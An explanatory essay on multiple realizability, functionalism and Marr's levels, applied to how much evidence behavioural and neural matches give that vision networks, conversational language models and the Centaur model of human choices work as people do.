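# Multiple realizability and the evidence that a neural network works as humans do

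## What does multiple realizability claim, and what is a human-like way of doing a task?

Multiple realizability is the thesis that physically different systems could produce the same mental state or function. A person and an octopus may both be hungry although their brains have little in common, and a machine with no brain might remember a face. The thesis comes from the philosophy of mind, where it has been the best-known argument against equating mental states with brain states since the late 1960s. It also matters in neuroscience and artificial intelligence, where researchers now compare artificial neural networks with human brains and often find that the two respond alike. Whether the network therefore works like a person depends on what "working the same way" means, and much of the vocabulary for answering that comes from philosophers and cognitive scientists of the 1960s to the 1980s.

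### Putnam's argument

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes, just as water is H2O. Polger notes in *Multiple Realizability* (2024) that water and H2O match one to one, since all water is H2O and all H2O is water. Hilary Putnam attacked the philosophers' identity theory in a 1967 paper that most people now read in its reprint, *The nature of mental states* (1975).

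Putnam did not think the theory absurd. It isn't refuted by the fact that people can know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains. Someone can likewise know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Putnam objected to the theory because he thought another hypothesis was more likely to be true.

1. If pain is a brain state, then there is some physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in.
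2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain.
3. Their brains differ so much that they are unlikely to share such a state. The theory also needs the state to turn up, as a matter of natural law, in any extraterrestrial that can feel pain.
4. The theory covers every psychological state, so a single exception defeats it. Hunger would do, if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while the physical states behind their hunger differ.
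5. There is very probably at least one such exception, so the theory is very probably false.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Putnam himself gave a reason to doubt. The eyes of the octopus and the mammal evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same physical structure. Putnam thought evolution might in principle have converged on one physical basis for pain as well, but he called this "an ambitious hypothesis", and still more ambitious if extended to every mental state. He also foresaw that a defender could define "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as one physical state, and he dismissed this as ad hoc.

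The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises: some mental kinds are multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds, and a kind that is multiply realizable cannot be identical to any one of those physical kinds. These premises entail that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind, so only the premises are open to dispute.

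The first premise can mean two things. Multiple realizability is the claim that different physical systems could produce the same mental state, and an imagined android in pain is enough to support it. Multiple realization is the stronger claim that different physical systems do produce the same mental state in existing creatures or machines. Polger's example is memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on a quite different structure, the mushroom bodies, in bees, though philosophers still dispute how many such cases are genuine. The same distinction applies to artificial systems. Even if a machine could perform some human function by other means, we need evidence about a particular machine to conclude that it does.

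### Functionalism

Putnam's alternative was an early version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of. Tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes the belief that something hurts, the wish for it to stop, and behavior such as crying out or nursing the injury. On this view, any internal state with that pattern of causes and effects is pain, whether neurons or something else produce it. Similarly, anything that does the job of catching mice counts as a mousetrap.

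Putnam explained the idea using a machine table, which gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. On his account, an organism is in pain when it has the right kind of table and receives the right kind of input. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so Putnam noted that even a body joined to a soul could fit one.

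Because the table contains internal states as well as outputs, two systems need more than matching behaviour to be functionally the same. But one physical system fits many tables, and Putnam conceded that everything is a machine of this kind under some description. So the claim that two systems share a functional organisation is indefinite until someone specifies the description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam later used multiple realizability against functionalism itself, arguing that systems in different computational states could share a mental state.

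Putnam observed in the 1967 paper that similar behaviour gives some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. That remark matters more here than whether the identity theory is correct. Over the following two decades, cognitive scientists took up the question of how much reason similar behaviour gives to suspect similar functional organisation.

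### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a vision researcher at MIT, distinguished three questions one can ask about any information-processing system. He explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of his book *Vision*.

The top level, which he called computational theory, concerns what the machine computes and why. The register adds because the rules that shoppers expect a bill to follow (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, returning an item cancels its price) together define addition and no other operation. This level of description does not depend on how the register represents numbers.

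The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some operations easy and others awkward. A register that uses Arabic numerals can add the rightmost digits first and carry when a column exceeds nine, but other algorithms would give the same total.

The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register, with neurons in place of transistors. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that never loses at tic-tac-toe.

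Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled. The hardware favours some algorithms over others but does not determine which one is used. In a brain, connections outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, because biological wires take little to make and grow in three dimensions. This suits methods that do many things at once. A conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, and it often does the same work better one step at a time.

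### Same answers and same steps

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn divided this scheme in two. In *What is Cognitive Science?* he calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the person's input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that produces that behaviour. In plainer terms, two systems are input-output equivalent if they give the same responses to the same inputs, whatever steps they use. They are algorithmically equivalent if they reach those responses by applying the same steps to the same internal representations.

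Two machines can multiply by different methods and give the same answers. Suppose one multiplies by repeated addition. To find 7 × 8, it starts at zero and adds 8 seven times, reaching 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48 and finally 56. The other stores a table of all the products from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12, and reads 56 from row 7, column 8. Because their answers to those 144 problems are identical, no one could tell the machines apart by examining correct answers.

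Response times could tell the two machines apart. The first machine needs two additions for 2 × 8 and nine for 9 × 8, so its response time increases linearly with the first number. The second takes about the same time for every product.

The two machines also make different mistakes. If each addition goes wrong one time in a hundred, the adding machine fails on about 2 percent of attempts at 2 × 8 and nearly 9 percent at 9 × 8, but the table machine's error rate need not rise with the size of the numbers. If the adding machine miscounts by one on 7 × 8, it gives 48 or 64. The table machine can also give those answers, by reading an adjacent row, but reading an adjacent column gives 49 or 63. A miscount can't produce these because it always gives a multiple of 8.

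Damage also affects the two machines differently. Erasing the table's cell for 7 × 8 makes the second machine fail on that product but not on 6 × 8 or 7 × 9. The adding machine can't lose 7 × 8 alone in this way, because it doesn't store that product in a separate place. If its adding part loses the ability to carry, it still gets 2 × 3 right but fails on 7 × 8 and most other large products. The same fault in an adding part doesn't affect the table.

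The equivalence is also limited to the inputs in the table. The adding machine gives 182 for 13 × 14, while the table has no entry. Input-output equivalence is always relative to some range of inputs, and an experimenter who tests only inputs within that range will not find out where it ends.

Psychologists have used this kind of evidence to study people. Pylyshyn describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorised a few letters, then saw a single letter and pressed a button to show whether it belonged to the set. Response times rose in a straight line with the size of the set, which suggests that people check the letters one at a time, even though it does not feel like a search. If they stopped at a match, a "yes" would take about half as many checks on average as a "no", so response times for "no" would rise about twice as steeply. Response times rose at the same rate for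 both answers, so people apparently check the whole set even after finding the letter, although Pylyshyn adds that disagreements persist.

Errors can provide similar evidence. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of Pylyshyn's 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, discusses BUGGY, a model that Brown and Burton built from the mistakes children make in subtraction. The mistakes looked like random, silly slips, but they turned out to be systematic once the researchers assumed a large number of very detailed rules and sub-procedures. Marr reports that psychological experiments persuaded him and Tomaso Poggio to give up their first algorithm as an account of how human vision matches the images in the two eyes. Their second algorithm, which solved the same problem differently, did better.

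The algorithm is still hard to identify. In simple arithmetic, people seem to recall the answers to small problems and work out larger ones, and their times and errors rise with the size of the numbers. Repeated addition would produce this rise, but so would a mixture of recall and calculation. What counts as one step also depends on the system. "Add 8" is a single step for a machine with a built-in adder but a whole procedure for a child who counts on fingers. Pylyshyn therefore argues in his chapter that every algorithm presupposes a set of basic operations, the functional architecture, and that nobody can claim algorithmic equivalence without independent evidence of what those operations are. Evidence of an intermediate stage shows that an operation is not basic, but failure to find one is only weak evidence that the operation is basic.

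*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that response times and verbal reports cannot favour one computational model over its rivals unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state, so research on mental procedures has to go together with research on the brain. If so, multiple realizability does not let psychology ignore neurons, and there is good reason to look at neural activity. Inferring algorithms from the activity of nerve cells is still risky, though, and Marr asked for "extreme caution" in doing so.

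### One rhythm, many circuits

Even circuits of a few cells can produce the same output with different internals. The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Part of it generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the circuit's properties must be set to produce this rhythm.

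They simulated a simplified version with three model neurons and seven connections. Each connection took one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance). A connection at the top of that range is strong enough to hold the receiving cell near a fixed voltage while the input lasts. They used five versions of the first neuron type, five of the second and six of the third, each with different amounts of the various ion currents. They ran all 20,250,000 circuits that these options allow.

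About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. They kept only the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average on all 15, which left 452,516, or 2.2 percent of all the circuits.

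Among these survivors, the strengths of six of the seven connections still ranged from zero to 100 nanosiemens. The strength of the seventh was critical, and it exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the circuits. In one pair of circuits with nearly indistinguishable rhythms, every conductance that the researchers plotted differed at least threefold. Most connection strengths still varied over the full range even within groups of circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10 percent on all 15 features.

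Nearly 98 percent of the circuits failed the stricter test. A strong connection in one place has to balance a weak one elsewhere. In later simulations, reported in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, model circuits with closely similar rhythms spread over more than 94 percent of the allowed range on seven of their 15 parameters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, another later simulation study, mainly found that the rhythm tolerates changes in the connections better than changes in the cells.

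The circuits all had the same types of cell and the same plan of connections, so a strict philosopher could call them one mechanism with different settings rather than a case of multiple realization. They were also simulations. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether real circuits vary in this way and whether a database of models can show that they do. Prinz and colleagues could point to measurements in which the same identified neuron had severalfold different conductances in different animals, but the simulations by themselves show only what is possible. That possibility is enough to create a problem for inferring internals from output, because someone who had only a perfect recording of the rhythm could not work out the strengths of most of the connections behind it. More demanding tests might rule out some of the circuits, as they do for the multiplying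 machines. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work under the chemicals that alter the rhythm in a living animal.

### Artificial neural networks and the word "human-like"

An artificial neural network, or network for short, is a system of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activity. The unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds into it by a connection strength, or weight, adds up the results and an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols, its activity is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where the *x*'s are the incoming activities, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the constant. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last gives a score for each label,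 such as "dog" or "teapot".

A training program sets a neural network's weights. The weights usually start at random values, and the program runs many examples through the network, measures the error in the output and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network is far from a biological circuit in its details. Even the simplified lobster neurons in the 2004 study had eight kinds of membrane conductance and fired spikes, whereas the state of a typical network unit is a single number.

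Training determines what a network computes, at least on the training examples, but not how it does so. The network also doesn't come with a list of instructions that we could compare with a human procedure. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that both network models and traditional symbol-processing models have internal states that represent things, but that only the traditional models require representations that combine like the words of a sentence. If people have such representations, as they also argued, then a network without them could match every human answer and still not be algorithmically equivalent to a person.

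So "this network recognises objects in a human-like way" is incomplete without a level of correspondence, meaning the respect in which the network has been compared with people or their brains. The network may give the same labels as people, make the same mistakes, or have units whose activity resembles that of a certain brain area. The claim may also be about the steps of the process, or about physical properties such as wiring length or energy use. A match at one level does not imply a match at the others. This applies to physical similarity too, since two devices could draw the same power while running entirely different algorithms. The claim must also specify how people do the task. If an adult recalls 3 × 4 but works out 17 × 6, a machine that looks up every product in a table is human-like, at the level of steps, only for the first problem.

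## What does a match with human behaviour show?

When a network gives the same answers as people, that is some evidence that it works as people do. The evidence is weaker if a network that works differently could easily have given the same answers. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) argue that researchers who compare networks with brains often neglect this possibility. Guest and Martin rewrote the reasoning behind claims in published papers as formal logic.

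### From a match to a mechanism

The reasoning, as they reconstruct it, is:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain recordings, then the model does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain recordings.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but its first premise has counterexamples. An adversarial image is one whose pixels someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network mislabels it. A network whose labels for ordinary photographs agree well with people's may label an altered picture of an obvious panda as a gibbon, which no person would do. So a model can correlate with human data without doing what humans do.

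Researchers rarely give up the premise or the model because of such failures. According to Guest and Martin, they usually conclude that the network needs different training or an extra component. When the next network matches human data, they again infer that it works like a brain. In practice, the field uses the conditional to confirm models but not to reject them.

Guest and Martin think the conditional should be reversed: if a model does what humans do, then it correlates with human data. That is much easier to accept, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because "If Q then P; P; therefore Q" is a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. They illustrate the problem with two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both show the right time, but nobody can learn about the clockwork one's gears by opening the microchip one.

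The charge is harsh on some of the researchers Guest and Martin quote, who wrote only that a match "suggests" a shared process or that a model "may" be a good analogy. Guest and Martin accept that such wording can make the claim probabilistic, but warn that readers may still draw the stronger conclusion. They also doubt that anyone would explicitly defend the first premise for something as complex as a brain. The remaining question is how much a match should raise our confidence that the process is shared.

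### Evidence by degrees

Scientists seldom have deductive proof. Astronomers had more reason to trust Newton's theory after Halley's comet returned roughly when predicted, although some other theory could have predicted the same return. Guest and Martin themselves note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They add that such inference works only when there are good explanations to choose from, which the field may not yet have.

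Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in confidence. A mechanism is the parts of a system, their activities and their organisation, which together produce what the system does. For the hypothesis that a network shares the human mechanism for some task, the rule is:

odds after a match = odds before × (chance of a match if the mechanism is shared ÷ chance of a match if it is not)

Suppose the odds that a network shares the human mechanism start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. Suppose also that a network with the human mechanism has a 90 percent chance of matching people on some test, and a network with a different mechanism has a 60 percent chance. Out of 100 networks, 20 share the mechanism, and 18 of them match. Of the other 80, 48 match. So 18 of the 66 matching networks share the mechanism, and a match raises the probability from 20 to about 27 percent.

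On a stricter test, a network with a different mechanism might have only a 10 percent chance of matching. Then 8 of the 80 networks with a different mechanism would match instead of 48, and 18 of the 26 matching networks would share the human mechanism. A match would therefore raise the probability of a shared mechanism to 69 percent.

Failing a test also lowers the probability that a network works as humans do, from 20 percent to about 6 percent for the easier test and about 3 percent for the stricter one. So Guest and Martin's complaint about ignored failures still holds when the argument uses probability instead of logic. It would take more than five independent matches on easy tests to provide as much evidence as one match on the strict test. Tests that use similar photographs are hardly independent, since a trick that works on one will probably work on the next.

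These numbers are invented. Nobody has counted the mechanisms that could pass a given test, and multiple realizability is a reason to expect many. Guest and Martin insist that probabilistic arguments also need premises that fit the facts. They borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. We can infer the melting point of every sample of a chemical element from that of one sample, but we can't do this for wax, because waxes differ in composition.

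Background facts can also change how likely a shared mechanism is before any test. Guest and Martin object to inferring from correlated activity in monkey and human visual cortex that both species draw the same distinctions between categories. But monkeys and humans inherited their visual systems from a common ancestor, which makes a shared mechanism more likely. Artificial networks have no such ancestry, so the case for a shared mechanism depends more on tests that a system with a different mechanism would probably fail. If the odds start even, a match on the easier test raises the probability of a shared mechanism to only 60 percent.

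### Conversation and the lookup table

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), ran the test with five-minute conversations. Judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a human persona.

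The philosopher Ned Block had argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no result of this kind could establish intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation lasting up to an hour. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the next line from it. After the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and it continues in this way. It would converse as sensibly as the people who compiled the conversations, but it would only be looking things up, like the multiplication machine with the stored table. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

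No one could build this machine. If a conversation has 100 words, and ten different words would make sense at each point, the table needs 10^100 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. But size matters when we ask what an actual machine is doing. Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that if a machine of physically possible size keeps passing the Turing test, it must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations.

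A long and varied conversation is therefore a hard test for pure lookup to pass, but a much easier one for other compact procedures, particularly in a language model trained largely to predict human writing.

### Accuracy and shared errors

For a similar reason, equal accuracy is weak evidence that a network works as humans do. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to judge whether a drawing of black lines on grey contained a closed outline. People are thought to do this by linking line segments across the whole picture. The network was right 99.95 percent of the time, and people 88 percent.

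The researchers then altered the drawings in 15 ways without retraining the network. It handled curved outlines and outlines with more sides, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines. People given white lines instead of black ones still scored 91 percent.

A second network, which could use only small patches of 33 by 33 pixels, reached almost 90 percent on the original task, so the task did not require following an outline around the picture. One useful clue was a loose end on a short line, because the distracting lines in the training pictures had no segments that short. This doesn't show how the original network did the task. The two networks probably used different clues, because the original network coped with a set of drawings that hid this one and the patch network did not.

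A network's failure to match human behaviour can mislead as well. Earlier researchers had found that networks without feedback connections could not reliably learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, and suggested that the judgment needs something like human attention or working memory. But Funke and colleagues trained a standard network without feedback to high accuracy on such problems, using 28,000 examples. They also found that a reported difference between people and networks in object recognition disappeared when the test conditions were more equal. A failure lowers the odds as sharply as in the calculation above only if the test was fair.

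Accuracy also hides which items a system gets wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), measured whether two systems fail on the same images, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the proportion of images on which the systems are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the proportion expected if their errors were independent. For systems with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, *c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Kappa is 1 when the systems always succeed and fail on the same images, and 0 when they do so only as often as chance predicts.

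Suppose two systems are each 80 percent accurate and agree in this sense on 84 of 100 images, with both right on 72 and both wrong on 12. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so *c*_exp is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

Shared errors are better evidence than equal accuracy, but two systems can share errors simply because some images are difficult for almost any system. Suppose two systems have nothing in common except that both always get the easier half of the images right and get 60 percent of the harder half right. Each is 80 percent accurate overall, and they agree on 76 percent of images, so kappa is 0.25. Kappa can also miss similarities when a system is very accurate. If the system never makes a mistake, its kappa with any person is zero, however similar the two may be inside. This version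 of kappa also ignores which wrong answer was given, so calling a cat a dog counts the same as calling it a truck.

Geirhos and colleagues found that people tend to fail on the same images as each other, and so do networks, even when their designs differ. The errors of people and networks overlapped only a little more than expected by chance. Their follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), found that networks trained on much larger sets of images often shared more errors with people, though a substantial gap remained.

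### Response times and learning

Response times can reveal processing steps that correct answers don't, as they did in Sternberg's memory experiments. Most networks that classify images are hard to test this way, because every image passes through the same number of layers and so takes the same amount of computation. A network with feedback connections can run for longer on some images than on others. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy in biological vision* (2020), Spoerer and colleagues let such networks run until their confidence in an answer reached a threshold. The time a network took on an image predicted how long people took on it, and these predictions were better than those from several networks without feedback.

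Slower responses to harder images favour feedback over a single pass, but many kinds of system would show the same slowing. A more specific pattern is more informative, such as the one in Sternberg's experiments, where response times for "yes" and "no" answers rose equally as the memorised list grew.

Children and language models also differ in how much language they learn from. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that children hear at most about ten million words a year. The language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which a child would take about 30,000 years to hear at that rate. Kodner and colleagues conclude that we can learn as much about human language from language models as we can about how birds fly from aeroplanes.

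The gap is strong evidence that people and language models learn differently. It is weaker evidence that the finished systems work differently, since one pupil may take a week and another a year to learn the same method of long division. Comparisons of learning speed can also be unfair to the network. People need only a few examples to grasp some visual puzzles, but Funke and colleagues note that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task.

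### Model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used each network to generate its own test. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity in some layer of a network as a natural input does.

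To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a layer's activity for a natural photograph. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image produced nearly the same activity in that layer. The later layers receive only this activity, so the network gives the photograph and its metamer the same label. People then tried to sort the metamers into 16 object categories. The researchers ran similar experiments with speech, using networks that recognise words.

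A network's metamers are different inputs that produce nearly the same activity in one of its layers. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise an object, people should be able to recognise its metamers. They usually could when the metamers came from early layers, but those from late layers often looked or sounded like meaningless noise, whether or not the network was trained with labels. Training networks to resist adversarial images made their metamers more recognisable to people, but still less recognisable than they were to the networks themselves. Other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people could not. So some of the differences a network ignores are specific to that network and not ones the task requires it to ignore.

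Changes in training improved the results, so networks can do better on this test without a change in the procedure, which may be unfair because it leads to inputs that no network or person would ever meet. The test reveals only differences that people notice but that do not affect a network's response. Researchers cannot make the corresponding metamers for a person, because they can't record a whole stage of the human visual system and adjust an image to match it.

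### Benchmarks and controlled experiments

Much of this work relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of images or tasks on which researchers score many models. Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that high scores on them reveal little about mechanism, because many features occur together in ordinary images. A cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network that relies on the fur will predict the labels of people who rely on the shape.

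In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that separated shape from texture, using pictures such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answered according to the shape, while standard networks mostly answered according to the texture. Bowers and colleagues reviewed many other findings from the psychology of vision and concluded that networks account for almost none of them. They want researchers to stop competing over predictions and build models that explain experiments like these, which change one factor to test a hypothesis.

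Several commentaries published with the article disagreed. Golan and colleagues replied that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks does not refute the approach. Love and Mok objected that a model should first be able to do the task. They argued that a collection of small models that each reproduce a few laboratory findings may never become a theory of vision. DiCarlo and colleagues complained that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model, and proposed adding more comparisons between models and people to the public benchmarks.

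Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos pointed out that networks change quickly. For example, Dehghani and colleagues, in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), reported a network that followed the shape in 87 percent of pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. That is much closer to how people respond, so these pictures no longer distinguish well between people and the best networks. They also do not show whether the network extracts shapes as people do.

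Adding experiments to benchmarks would answer much of Bowers and colleagues' objection, provided that researchers report each result separately. A model can score well on average over a hundred tests even if it fails the one test that distinguishes between two mechanisms.

### Centaur

The same dispute has arisen over Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, into ordinary text. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what one participant saw and chose on every trial.

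The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They left its weights unchanged and added new ones, equal in number to 0.15 percent of the originals. Training adjusted only the new weights, based only on errors in predicting the participants' responses.

Binz and colleagues scored each model by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made. Lower scores are better, and giving each of two options a probability of 50 percent scores 0.69. For participants left out of its training data, Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to giving the person's choice a probability of about 64 percent. The corresponding figures were about 56 percent for Llama without the extra training and about 57 percent for the specialised cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

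Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. Centaur had trained on a version of the two-step task, a game in which a player picks one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets, and then makes another choice that may yield treasure. The researchers tested it on a version with magic carpets instead of spaceships. They also tested it on a gambling task with three options and on logic problems based on a law school admission test.

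| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three-option gambling task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

These are impressive predictions. The psychologist Russ Poldrack, who did not work on Centaur, told The New York Times that it was the first model to do all these kinds of task just as a human subject does (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*). But the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Researchers normally fit such a model to each person separately. Here each one had to use the same parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from the transcript.

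Training on human choices also makes a match less informative about mechanism, because the training rewards matching those choices. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that the same method could reproduce almost any regular pattern of behaviour, including patterns that no person shows and that established theories of cognition rule out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes.

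Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's strategies in economic games with 64 percent accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35 percent. This shows that the trained model is specific to people. Orr and colleagues, however, object to the method, which might have fitted the artificial player just as well if the model had been trained on that player's choices.

### Removing the instructions

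If Centaur does the tasks as people do, its predictions should depend on what the task is. Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could beat specialised models even when the text described no task. When they removed the participant's earlier choices on other tasks, Centaur did worse than the specialised models. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

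Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They tried three changes:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the misleading order. It beat them on two when it was given only the choices. But it did best on every task with the original text, so it does make some use of the context.

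Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The order to output J is weak evidence for this. Centaur's job is to predict what the participant did, and the transcript still showed the participant pressing other keys, so a person trying to predict the next key would also ignore the order. The condition with only the choices is more informative because it shows that a model can beat specialised theories on some tasks without any information about the task, perhaps by picking up a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

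Such habits are part of human behaviour, and a complete model should include them. But including them doesn't show that the model learns about rewards, weighs evidence or plans the way people do.

In the Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said that four tasks could not refute the broader programme. But he thought Liu and Ding's results were enough to shift the burden of proof to those who say that Centaur captures human thinking. Binz and colleagues had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's work when Live Science published the article.

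### Running the model on its own choices

Predicting one choice at a time is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. For example, in a game with two slot machines where the better machine changes halfway through, a player might choose the left machine 55 times, notice the change and then choose the right one 45 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a program that played the game by this rule would never switch machines.

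Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur and Llama on a game of this kind, using a simple learning model as the standard of comparison. Centaur predicted the learning model's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, continuing from its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the change and in some runs never switched. Llama's behaviour was closer to the learning model's. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur kept using old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

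Binz and colleagues and Namazova and colleagues report conflicting results on the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left to make. When Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own choices, it scored 54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored a similar amount. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of the number of remaining choices, and that its choices did not improve over the trials as people's did.

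Both findings could be right, since scores with similar averages can change differently over time. Binz and colleagues' equivalence test allowed the averages to differ by up to three points, slightly more than one standard deviation of the human scores. The effect of the remaining choices is more informative, because researchers designed the task to measure it.

### Human limits and rival models

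A model with the human mechanism should also share human limits. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks even the most basic of these and behaves very differently from people in simple experiments. *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, published by his university, reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. Critics found that it recalled far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times, according to a news story in Science (2025).

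Binz and colleagues partly address response times by estimating them from the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions, since people usually take longer when several responses are about equally likely. A statistical model built on this uncertainty accounted for 87 percent of the variance in nearly four million response times, compared with 75 percent for Llama and 77 percent for the specialised models. But these estimates are derived from the predicted choices, not from how long Centaur itself took. Orr and colleagues note that Centaur doesn't specify how long any mental process should last.

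They also point out that Centaur and the participants did not do quite the same experiments. Many participants saw pictures or had to respond to timed signals, whereas Centaur received text. Nobody had given people the text versions, so it is unclear whether people would behave the same way on them.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) looked for other systems that could pass the same test. They gave five language models information about the two-step task but did not train them on the collection of human choices. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The comparison is rough because the researchers estimated these models' probabilities by asking for each answer 150 times, but took Centaur's directly from the model. Still, it suggests that a good score on this task does not depend on what Centaur learned from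 those choices.

Da Pelo and colleagues also checked Centaur against theories of how people play the game. According to these theories, people update their estimates of each option after every reward and combine these estimates with the chances of reaching each planet. Their working memory holds only three or four items. The researchers judged that Centaur meets just one requirement, keeping information available between a choice and its outcome.

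Some of those judgments go beyond the evidence. Centaur's weights stay fixed while it plays, so Da Pelo and colleagues judge that it doesn't learn from rewards as humans do. But a network can also keep updated estimates in its activity, and ruling that out would require examining the activity.

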